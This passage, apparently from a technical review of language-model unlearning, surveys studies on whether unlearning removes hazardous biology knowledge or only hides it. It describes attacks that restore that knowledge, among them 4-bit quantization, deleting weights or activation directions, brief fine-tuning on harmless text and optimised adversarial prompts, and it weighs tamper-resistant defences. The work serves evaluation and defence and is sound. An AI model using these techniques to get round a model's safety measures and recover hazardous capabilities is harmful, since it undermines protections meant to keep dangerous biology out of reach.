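| Both of these, plus readings of individual neurons | 75% |

If these rates were the sensitivities of a capability test with no false alarms, a null result would raise the probability that the capability is absent from 50% to 63% for the first set of tools and to 80% for the third. That is a real improvement, but the best auditor still missed a quarter of the behaviours. The figures also don't transfer directly to unlearning. The auditor was looking for something that fine-tuning had added, and could use the change in the weights to decide where to look, whereas knowledge from a model's original training has no comparable change to examine. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using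 a description of what each adapter had been trained to do.

Neuron readings are still incomplete. For years most researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons, since the same neuron might respond to academic citations, Korean text and web addresses. Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons are easier to understand by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and both times it makes the word "John" more likely. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

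The John neuron also shows why it is difficult to remove one subject without harming others. Deleting it would make the model worse at both naming a hacking tool and handling the New Testament.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, up from the 1.7% that he had managed to interpret in 2023. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is more cautious, and thinks researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could serve another purpose in combination with others. A tester who checks neurons one by one could therefore miss dangerous knowledge that depends on several of them together.

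## What small changes to the weights recover

Inspection works best when the tester has some idea where in the model to look. A tester who has none can instead change the weights slightly and ask the same questions again. If unlearning has only blocked knowledge that the model still holds, a small change may break the block and leave the knowledge intact.

### Rounding every weight

People who run a language model on their own computer often round its weights first to save memory, which is called quantization. Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 possible values for each weight in a group. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that quantization can undo unlearning. They fine-tuned models on the Harry Potter novels or on BBC news articles, then used gradient ascent or NPO to make the models unlearn those texts. In most runs they protected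 performance on the retain set by training on it or by penalising drift from the original model's predictions. They also fine-tuned a reference model without the forget set.

The table shows how closely each model continued passages from the novels, where 100 is a word-for-word match:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never-trained reference | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
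| Gradient ascent, penalty on drift | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, penalty on drift | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |

At full precision, the two models trained with a penalty on drift score about the same as the reference. Rounding their weights to 4 bits brings their scores close to those of the original model rounded the same way.

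To round a group of weights to $N$ bits, the software calculates a step size $\Delta$ from the largest weight in the group and moves each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of it:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Suppose the largest weight is 200. With 4 bits, the step is 25. If unlearning changed a weight from 30 to 31, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is about 1.56, so the values round to 29.7 and 31.3 and the change survives. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, a change of size $\delta$, smaller than the step size $\Delta$, moves it across a boundary with probability $\delta/\Delta$. The 4-bit steps are 16 times as wide, so far fewer changes survive, and most of the unlearned model's weights round to the same values as the original's.

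Developers keep these changes small to protect the model's general ability. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is usually 0.00001 or less for unlearning, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of the smaller Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation by unlearning at higher rates, in only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. The unlearning then survived rounding. A model trained by gradient ascent with a penalty on drift scored 16.6 before 4-bit rounding and 16.4 after. But larger changes can do more damage, and one model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

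Recovering passages by rounding the weights is strong evidence of suppression, because rounding applies the same rule to every weight without using the novels. The recovered passages must therefore have come from the unlearned model. Rounding also slightly lowered the reference's score, which rules out a false alarm. A low score that survives rounding is much weaker evidence of removal, because a developer can make the blocking changes large enough to survive rounding too.

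On average, models unlearned with methods that protected the retain set kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. These percentages overstate how much knowledge remained, because even a model never trained on the texts would score above zero. On questions about the news articles, after rounding, such a reference model scored 36.0 and the original model scored 54.4, so the reference would count as having kept two thirds of the knowledge. The word-for-word passages are better evidence because they are much harder to guess.

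### Deleting weights and directions

Rounding to 4 bits also deletes the smallest weights. In the example, it sets every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 to zero. A tester can delete weights more selectively. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in unlearned Zephyr models that mattered for text on the forgotten subject but not for general questions. Deleting 0.9% of an RMU model's weights this way raised its WMDP biology score from 29.9% to 54.0%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Deleting 2.0% of an NPO model's weights raised its score from 29.5% to 40.4%.

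This evidence is less clean than the evidence from rounding because the researchers used hazardous text to choose which weights to delete, and that choice could carry some information from the text. There is also no comparison model that was never trained on the knowledge WMDP tests. Still, deleting weights can't add new facts to the remaining ones, and it would be surprising if the choice alone supplied the answers to hundreds of questions.

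Arditi and Chughtai's experiment with RMU missed knowledge that was still in the model. Removing a single direction from the activations at every layer raised the score to 54.2%, which could have meant that the rest of the knowledge was gone. But when Łucki and colleagues removed a different direction at each layer, the score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's.

### Retraining on ten harmless questions

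Brief fine-tuning often recovers more than rounding or deleting weights, even when the retraining text doesn't contain the answers. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on ten harmless biology questions from the retain set, and its score on the 1,273-question WMDP biology test rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, a gain of about 400 correct answers. The ten questions were multiple-choice, so they may have taught the model to pick a letter again, but they could hardly have taught it the answers to the test. Five questions from the forget set had a similar effect, raising the score to 62.4%.

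The NPO model reached only 52.7% after training on the ten harmless questions, but both models recovered fully after training on 1,000 questions from the retain set. The 52.7% score is therefore weak evidence that NPO had removed some of the knowledge.

### Related text works better

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested more directly whether a model can recover a fact that is missing from the retraining text. They used gradient ascent to unlearn TOFU's fictitious authors from a small model, then retrained it on text that mentioned only one of an author's books. In one example, the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law" as the title of another of his books, but after retraining it gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan". The author is invented and the retraining text never mentioned this title, so the model must have kept it from the TOFU data it had supposedly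 unlearned.

In another experiment, researchers made Llama 2 memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it. They gave the model the first half of 80-word passages and measured how closely it reproduced the second half, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.84 before unlearning and 0.03 after unlearning with NPO. When the unlearned model was retrained on general facts about the main characters, written by a GPT model, its score rose to 0.72. The facts included no text from the excerpt, and nobody could reconstruct the passages from them. This evidence that the model had retained the text is nearly as convincing as recovery by rounding.

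Their result on hazardous biology is harder to interpret. They retrained Zephyr on general paragraphs based on public articles, after checking that none directly answered a test question. A language model then graded Zephyr's written answers from 1 to 10. Gradient ascent had lowered the average grade from 5.92 to 1.27, and retraining raised it to 6.2. A grade above the original model's does not necessarily mean more knowledge, since in one printed example the original said it could not do what the question asked, then gave some general information.

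A simpler experiment shows how such a recovery can happen. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn the lists. The unlearned model never produced the pair. They retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared, and measured how often it produced "Anthony Mark":

| Retraining steps | Pair seen once in original training | Seen 3 times | Seen 5 times | Seen 7 times |
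|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them, so restoring one name also restored the other. In a similar test, retraining on lists of women's names restored the pair in 20% of cases, and retraining on gibberish did so in 9%. Retraining on unrelated text is therefore a less sensitive test, and related text may recover a fact that unrelated text does not.

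The result also depends on how the tester asks. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions but could not restore its ability to complete sentences.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

The widest comparison is by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 to remove hazardous biology knowledge and saved eight versions from each training run. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They tested these models with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering, including changing the activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning.

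The table shows results for the best version from five of the methods. The second and third columns give the highest score that any attack of that type reached. The last column gives scores on a general test of written answers.

| Method | WMDP biology | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
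| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text point in a different direction from the original model's. It had the best overall balance of low hazardous knowledge and preserved ability, and prompts recovered almost none of the hazardous knowledge. A tester who saw only the first two columns could reasonably have concluded that the method had removed the knowledge. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

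Fine-tuning quickly undid most of the methods. A single training step on 64 harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight. Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning took no more than 16 steps, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps, a discrepancy that doesn't affect the single-step result.

Across the study's 65 models, the success rates of the prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with each other, while the correlations for tampering attacks were mostly weaker. A tester who has already tried five kinds of prompt will probably learn more from one round of fine-tuning than from a sixth kind of prompt.

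### Why test weights that nobody else can change

These tests can be useful even to a company that keeps its weights private. Its customers can't change the weights, but they could find prompts that nobody has yet thought of. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what such prompts could achieve. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning raised the score at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack that it kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well in 60 models.

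The likely reason is that a prompt can only use calculations that the existing weights allow, while fine-tuning changes the weights. If even fine-tuning can't bring an answer back, a prompt probably can't either. But when fine-tuning does bring an answer back, a prompt may not. Tampering raised the score of the representation rerouting model to 66%, while the best prompt reached only 28%. Recovery through tampering therefore shows that the knowledge is still in the weights, but not that an API customer could reach it.

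RMU shows why a company should still treat recovery by fine-tuning as a warning. Li and colleagues knew that fine-tuning could restore an RMU model's knowledge, but their search for a prompt that would do so failed after 2,500 steps. Łucki and colleagues later adapted the search to RMU. Using the model's weights and six questions, they found a single piece of text that raised the score on the whole biology test from 29.9% to 53.9% when placed before each question. Anyone who can prompt the model could use that text without access to the weights.

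The comparison rests on 65 models that are far from independent trials, since all derive from the same Llama model and come from nine training runs. The prompt attacks had to use one text for every question, and a prompt written for a particular question might work better. Tampering results on WMDP were also poor predictors of scores on a different biology test from the UK institute.

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model has a more immediate reason to run these tests. K-FADE, one of the methods Shone and Dunlap examined, does not resist full fine-tuning either. But *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) shows that the company can save the change K-FADE made to the weights and reapply it after a customer fine-tunes the model, which largely restores the unlearning. This helps only if the company, not the customer, controls the final weights.

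### Methods designed to resist tampering

Developers of open models need unlearning that lasts after they release the weights. TAR, the best-known early attempt at this, simulates a short fine-tuning attack at each training step, then adjusts the model so that the attack would recover less of the removed capability. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first released in 2024) that TAR's safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

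Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined several such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and warned that tests can easily make them look more durable than they are. They advised developers to limit their claims to precisely defined attacks. Łucki and colleagues noted that TAR stops some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others.

Che and colleagues' results were more favourable to TAR in one respect, since only one of nine fine-tuning settings raised the model's score by more than ten points. But TAR had also damaged the model's fluency. Its written answers scored 1.2 out of 10, so few people would want to use it. It still scored 54% on MMLU, compared with 64% for the original, so its failure on hazardous biology was not simply an inability to answer multiple-choice questions.

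Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning is easy to reverse because it mostly damages what hazardous and harmless text have in common, and they propose a newer approach that tries to avoid this damage. When they made a small Llama forget that Paris is the capital of France, the same change weakened its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as much. Any text about capitals would then help to repair both. This would explain why harmless biology text restores hazardous knowledge.

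CIR removes the most common directions from the activations and the training signals before it calculates each change to the weights. What remains is more specific to the fact the model should forget. Sondej and Yang stopped the unlearning as soon as the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. They then retrained the model for 100 passes through 80% of the WMDP facts and tested it on the other 20%. On biology, CIR lowered accuracy after this retraining 80 times as much as the best rival method.

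That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes from dividing by a small number. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the rival's reduction must have been at most 1.25 points. A more useful finding comes from 50 runs that continued past the 0.1% limit. Retraining reversed some of the unlearning done after that point, but almost none of the unlearning done before it. A developer could use this to decide when to stop unlearning.

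### RepSelect

The best 2026 result comes from the successor to CIR, which Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, tested on three models with five kinds of material, including hazardous biology and flattery. Instead of removing common directions completely, RepSelect shrinks them. If $c_i$ is the size of the activations along one of the $k$ strongest directions, and $\lambda_i$ is the strength of that direction, the method replaces $c_i$ with

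$$c_i'=\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\,c_i,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the weakest of the $k$ strengths. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps only 5% of its size, while all directions outside the $k$ strongest stay the same. The method treats the training signals similarly.

Sondej and colleagues also measured where retraining changes the model. Of the changes a simulated attacker made to the strong directions they analysed, 34% were in the top 50 directions. The figure was 33% to 41% for older unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. The attacker's changes are therefore much less likely to undo RepSelect's.

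The researchers retrained each model for ten passes on material similar to the test questions but separate from them, and recorded the highest probability of a correct answer at any point. RepSelect reduced that probability by 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method did, and MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original. In the strongest test, an attacker who knew how RepSelect works designed the retraining to exploit it, but did no better than an ordinary attacker.

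This is good evidence that RepSelect is harder to undo than older methods, but weaker evidence that it removes knowledge. Sondej and colleagues ran 30 trials for each method and picked the settings that gave the lowest score after the same kind of fine-tuning attack used in the evaluation. They reused those settings for the attacker who knew the method. The older methods had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but the scores may be too optimistic. The study also has no reference model that was never trained on the removed facts, because the researchers avoided benchmarks like TOFU. They argued that fine-tuned facts may be easier to remove than facts from a model's original training.

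### How long to keep trying

A null result from a relearning test applies only to the number of steps, the text and the settings tested. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with names, a tester who stopped after seven steps would have recovered the most frequent pair in only 8% of cases, and ten more steps would have raised this to 100%. But in the same researchers' TOFU experiment, recovery declined after about 40 steps, so testers should check the model throughout retraining and keep the highest score, as Sondej and colleagues did.

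The learning rate can matter as much as the number of steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrained a set of published unlearned models on hazardous biology material that excluded the test questions. None of the models resisted retraining once enough learning rates had been tried. The study did not test CIR because no model trained with it was publicly available.

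A small example shows how a model can resist one learning rate without having lost anything. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. Only the product $ab$ affects the output, so the model behaves the same with $a=10$ and $b=0.1$ as with $a=b=1$. But if training pushes on the product with strength $g$, one small step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the product by about

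$$\eta\,g\,(a^2+b^2).$$

This is 50 times as much in the first case as in the second. A developer could therefore slow relearning by rebalancing the weights, without removing any knowledge. An attacker could cancel the effect by raising $\eta$.

Removing a capability also doesn't guarantee that relearning it will be slow. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a case in which a model never saw the relevant dataset, yet can acquire the capability in a single training step. To guarantee slow recovery, a developer therefore has to make assumptions about how the attacker will train the model, as well as about what its weights contain.

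Most published tests use far less retraining than a determined attacker could. Che and colleagues used at most 400 examples, and RepSelect's retraining set for biology had 282. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case test could collect relevant data and spend millions of dollars on computing. Even a small amount of retraining usually undoes unlearning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that attackers have consistently reversed leading methods within dozens of training steps.

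When a test finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how much the testers tried. "Resists fine-tuning" is too vague to check. If a report said that accuracy rose by less than two points within 1,000 steps of training on 300 related texts, at each of six learning rates, outsiders would know what to try next. Shared tools such as *TamperBench* (2026), which collects attacks and defences in one test suite, make such tests easier to repeat and extend.

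## Whether retraining reveals old knowledge or teaches it again

The longer a tester retrains an unlearned model, the greater the risk that the retraining itself teaches the model the knowledge the tester is looking for. Rounding the model's weights avoids this risk because it adds no text. Feng and colleagues argue that the risk from retraining and optimised prompts makes many published reports of failed unlearning inconclusive.

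### Improving on questions about unknown authors

Feng and colleagues began with Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model released before the TOFU benchmark. It therefore had no knowledge of TOFU's fictitious authors to recover. The researchers generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, ten for each, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. A tester who saw the same improvement in a model that had unlearned TOFU would probably have reported recovered knowledge.

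They blame spurious correlations between the questions. Phi-1.5 may have learned to answer with a letter, or the right options may differ from the wrong ones in length or style. How they divided the questions could also matter. They expected no overlap because the questions concern different authors, but there are ten questions about each author. If they picked 500 questions at random, instead of keeping each author's questions together, more than 90% of the held-out questions would be about an author who also appears in a training question. A model that had learned an author's birthplace could then often guess the author's language.

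This doesn't explain every recovery. The ten harmless questions with which Łucki and colleagues largely undid RMU were only a tenth of the smallest set that Phi-1.5 trained on. (Feng and colleagues cite another result from that study, a score of 62.4%, as coming from training on five questions from the retain set. Those five came from the forget set, but the slip makes little difference.)

A stricter measure can also reduce false alarms. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) made models unlearn a tenth of TOFU, then retrained them on a tenth of what they had unlearned. They gave the same retraining to a reference model that had never been trained on the unlearned data. They measured extraction strength, which is high if a model can complete an answer from its first few words. The reference model's extraction strength stayed low, so a rise in an unlearned model is good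 evidence that knowledge had survived. Extraction strength rebounded sharply in a model unlearned with standard RMU, but stayed close to the reference model's with a version of NPO that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of one weight at a time.

Retraining can even bring back forgotten answers better when the training text leaves them out. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten authors from the TOFU benchmark, then asked for their full names, giving only details such as a date and place of birth. They retrained the model separately on two sets of questions. The first mentioned the forgotten names but asked about other things, such as where those authors were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first set never brought the forgotten names back, but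 the second did within a few updates.

The model had to give each name exactly, and nobody could infer "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from the name of an author born in Taipei. If retraining had taught the model the names again, retraining on text that contained them should have worked better. Unlearning seems to have blocked a way of answering, which retraining on similar wording then restored.

Yoon and colleagues also re-examined the evidence that retraining works better with text on the forgotten topic. Earlier comparisons had often given the model more training steps on the related text than on the unrelated text. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for both and compared the best score reached at any step, most of the advantage disappeared. When the forgotten topic was Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as descriptions of the characters. A tester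 should therefore vary the form of the retraining text as well as its subject.

### Whether a prompt can carry the answers

A prompt can't change the weights, but it can still supply information. Feng and colleagues point out that the prompt with which Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's biology score by 24 points was long enough to contain the answers. It has 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it can carry up to

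$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\text{ bits}.$$

It takes two bits to specify one of four options. They estimate that about 55% of nearly 1,300 answers were correct, which requires

$$1{,}300\times 0.55\times 2=1{,}430\text{ bits}.$$

This second figure is too high, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. Storing the answers to 40% of the questions and guessing the rest would give a score of 55%, and takes 1,040 bits. The most efficient code possible would need fewer than 400, so the prompt had more than enough room.

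But a prompt large enough to hold the answers does not necessarily contain them. Łucki and colleagues fitted the prompt to six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and the search never used the other 1,267 questions. The search did use the unlearned model's weights, but if information about the other answers entered the prompt from there, the weights still held it, which is what the test was meant to find out. The search also compared the unlearned model's activations with the original's, but it is hard to see how activations on six questions could reveal hundreds of unrelated answers. Even if the prompt did contain the answers, the model would have to find the right one for each question without having been trained to do so.

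A more realistic worry is that the prompt conveyed a general habit that helps in exams, such as choosing the most detailed option. Conveying such a habit would take very few bits, and six questions might be enough to find it.

Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment to show that a prompt can inject knowledge. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then fitted a prompt to this model using seven of the questions. When they added the same prompt before the questions for a copy of Llama without this training, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers.

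The prompt probably did not carry those answers from one model to the other. The search rewarded it for only seven of them, and the ordinary Llama had no more training than the RMU model in decoding answers hidden in a prompt. The prompt could instead have given Llama a test-taking habit, or helped it use biology it already knew. Small models often do badly on multiple-choice tests because they favour particular letters, and a prompt that corrected this would help the model show what it already knew rather than add new knowledge.

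A control prompt could help separate these explanations, but the study reports none. For example, the researchers could have fitted a prompt to a copy of Llama that had memorised a history exam. If that prompt helped just as much with biology, the gain would not depend on memorised biology answers.

Even without a control, the experiment shows that an optimised prompt can add 14 points when there is no unlearning to undo. Some of the RMU model's 24-point gain may have the same cause. To estimate how much, a tester could fit a prompt to the original Zephyr in the same way and see how far its score rises above 64.4%. Subtracting 14 from 24 would be wrong, because the two gains came from different models. The case against RMU doesn't depend on this prompt, since removing directions from the model's activations restored the whole score.

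### Recovery in one format but not another

With the same prompt, the model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues looked at which answer letter it preferred, but 26.3% when they let it write freely and checked what it had written.

The lower score makes it doubtful that the prompt restored a usable capability, but it doesn't show that the information was missing. A model with no information about the answers would not choose the right letter on 53.9% of 1,273 questions. Łucki and colleagues had noticed a similar gap. Their prompts could easily restore fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong, and the prompts with the highest test scores did not always restore fluency.

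The effect of retraining also depended on format. Feng and colleagues retrained two models, one that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions and one that had unlearned it from scientific papers, on harmless text in both formats. Recovery usually took fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. The retrained models also tended to regain the original model's accuracy at choosing letters, but not at ranking the full text of the options, particularly after NPO. Shone and Dunlap found the opposite pattern in many unlearned models, which could still rank full answers correctly but not choose the right letter. A tester who uses only one format could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much of the capability remains.

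Feng and colleagues recommend that testers report results in several formats and set an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may supply. The adversarial compression ratio, which has such a limit built in, divides the length of an answer by the length of the shortest added text that makes the model produce it. If the ratio is above 1, the added text was too short to spell the answer out token by token. On biology questions, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original Zephyr, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. Predictable phrases also compress well, so a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the model knows the particular fact, and the ratio for a never-trained model would again be the best comparison.

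### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

A tester can instead choose retraining material that can't teach the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) make a model unlearn a collection of unrelated facts, retrain it on some of them, and test it on the rest. The retraining may remove whatever is blocking the whole collection. If the retraining facts don't help anyone guess the test facts, any correct answers beyond guesswork must come from knowledge the model still had.

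They used four collections:

| Dataset | Contents | Why one part should not reveal another |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Twentieth-century events and their dates | Knowing one date seldom helps with another |
| MMLU | Academic exam questions | The two parts come from different subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and computer security questions | The researchers removed similar questions and ones that test a shared skill |
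| Random Birthdays | Random names and birth years | A random number generator chose the years |

In each trial, the researchers retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that a method that blocked only one wording would not seem to have removed the knowledge. They tested three unlearning methods, RMU, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers, mainly on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. Their main results cover versions of these methods that lowered accuracy on material the model was meant to keep by no more than 5%.

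In every case, retraining brought the unlearned model to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Retraining still restored much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge about dates when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%.

The 88% figure overstates the recovery somewhat because it doesn't allow for guessing. If the retrained original scores 70%, for example, a model that scores 25% by guessing every answer has a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting those 25 points from both scores would lower a rate of 88% to 81%, which is still a clear failure to remove the information.

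The birthdays provide the best check that retraining did not teach the answers. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its highest score on the held-out people was 31.2%. This is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but they tried several learning rates, tested the model after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best result, which would be above 25% even if the model were only guessing.

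This check can't be used on the other three datasets, because Llama's original training data already covered their subjects. For WMDP, Deeb and Roger used a computed similarity measure to discard questions that resembled each other, then inspected the closest remaining pairs by hand. This removed about three quarters of the questions. Retraining may still have taught the kind of exam habits that could explain Phi-1.5's improvement. However, the original model was retrained in the same way, and recovery was also high for the birthdays, where the control had gained very little.

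They also tested whether their method could find knowledge that was certainly there. They taught a model the random birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then used gradient difference on the upper half to make it forget some people and remember others. The lower half still held the forgotten years, but the model scored only 32% on them. After retraining on some of the forgotten people, it scored 92% on the rest.

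That is strong evidence that the method can detect this kind of suppression, but Deeb and Roger acknowledge that there could be other kinds. If unlearning blocked each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the rest. The method also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it doesn't suit abilities such as programming, where teaching one part also helps with the others.

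*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used a similar design and found little recovery. It took a model that had unlearned five topics and retrained it on two of them. The model then answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. This could mean that most of the knowledge was gone, or that unlearning had blocked each topic separately. Without a comparison model that never learned these topics, it is also unclear whether the nine correct answers were recovered or guessed.

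### A measure of recovery with a control

The birthday check suggests a better measure for other experiments. A tester gives the never-trained reference exactly the same retraining as the unlearned model. If $U$ is the unlearned model's score after retraining, $N$ the reference's score after retraining and $O$ the original model's score, then

$$r=\frac{U-N}{O-N}.$$

A value of 1 means the unlearned model does as well as the original, and 0 means it does no better than a model that had only the retraining to learn from.

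Suppose an original model scores 64% and the unlearned model scores 50% after retraining. If the never-trained model reaches 28%, $r$ is $(50-28)/(64-28)$, or 0.61, and much of the knowledge had probably survived. If the never-trained model reaches 48%, $r$ is $(50-48)/(64-48)$, or 0.13, and the retraining explains nearly all of the unlearned model's improvement, even though its score is the same as in the first case.

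The second estimate is also less certain, because the gap between the original and the reference is small. On a test with 1,273 questions, sampling error alone would give a margin of about ±0.09 in the first case and ±0.23 in the second, if the errors in the three scores are independent. An $r$ of 0.13 would then be compatible with no recovery. If retraining also helps the original model, for instance by teaching it the exam format, the tester should use the original model's score after retraining, as Deeb and Roger did.

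In the stress test, the original model scored 98%, the retrained model 92% and the never-trained model 31.2%. This gives a rough value of 0.91 for $r$, the retrained model's lead over the never-trained model divided by the original model's lead over it.

When no reference exists, the score from guessing can replace $N$. This gives an upper limit on $r$ as long as the unlearned model scores below the original, because a higher $N$ would lower $r$. Xiao, Xu and colleagues applied Deeb and Roger's test to newer methods in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). On computer security questions, where the original Llama scored 57.6%, retraining raised an RMU model's score from 28.7% to 54.6%. It raised the score of their best model, which had kept almost all of its general ability, only from 25.9% to 31.6%. Their method avoids changing the directions along which activations vary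 most, because retraining restores those most easily.

With $N$ set to 25%, the upper limit on $r$ is 0.91 for RMU and 0.20 for the newer method. If a never-trained model would reach 31.6% after the same retraining, the limits fall to 0.88 and 0. The conclusion about RMU therefore hardly depends on the missing control, but without that control we can't tell whether the newer method left any detectable knowledge.

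The final scores are also more informative than the size of the rise. With an earlier version of the newer method, the score rose 17 points, from 20.2% to 37.2%, but nearly five of those points only brought the model back up to the level of guessing.

### How quickly a model relearns

Testers can also measure how fast knowledge returns. Psychologists have long done this with people. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus reported memorising lists of nonsense syllables and measuring how much less practice he needed to learn them again later. He chose nonsense so that existing associations would help as little as possible, much as Deeb and Roger chose random birthdays. For a model, the equivalent measure is

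$$\text{savings}=1-\frac{\text{steps the unlearned model needs}}{\text{steps a never-trained model needs}}.$$

In Shilov and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia, the RMU model needed 50 steps of retraining and the strictly filtered model needed 350, which gives the RMU model savings of 86%. The weakly filtered model needed 325 steps, for savings of only 7%, perhaps because its knowledge of medicine and chemistry helped or because the weak filter had let some biology through.

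The speed at which a model relearns a capability means little unless we know how fast a model never trained on it would learn it. Łucki and colleagues described their models' recovery as disproportionately fast, but they had no never-trained model for comparison.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared how much recovery different kinds of text produce. They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, an open model, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to zero. They then retrained it on varying amounts of text, measured relative to the size of the forget set:

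| Amount of text | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The unrelated text contained none of the forgotten material, but the 65.7% in the last row may still overstate how much of that material survived. Gradient ascent had probably ruined the whole model, since at a slightly lower learning rate the same procedure cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2%. Retraining on almost any text would repair some general ability, and a model with that ability can predict part of an abstract it has never read. The comparison doesn't show how large that part is, because it includes no model that was never trained on the forgotten material.

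The results for 10% are more informative because the amount of text was the same for all three sources, and only text from the forget set had much effect. Memorising a tenth of the forget set could account for only about ten points of the 67.3%. The rest must come from surviving knowledge or from a general skill at predicting this kind of text, and distinguishing between them would again require a control.

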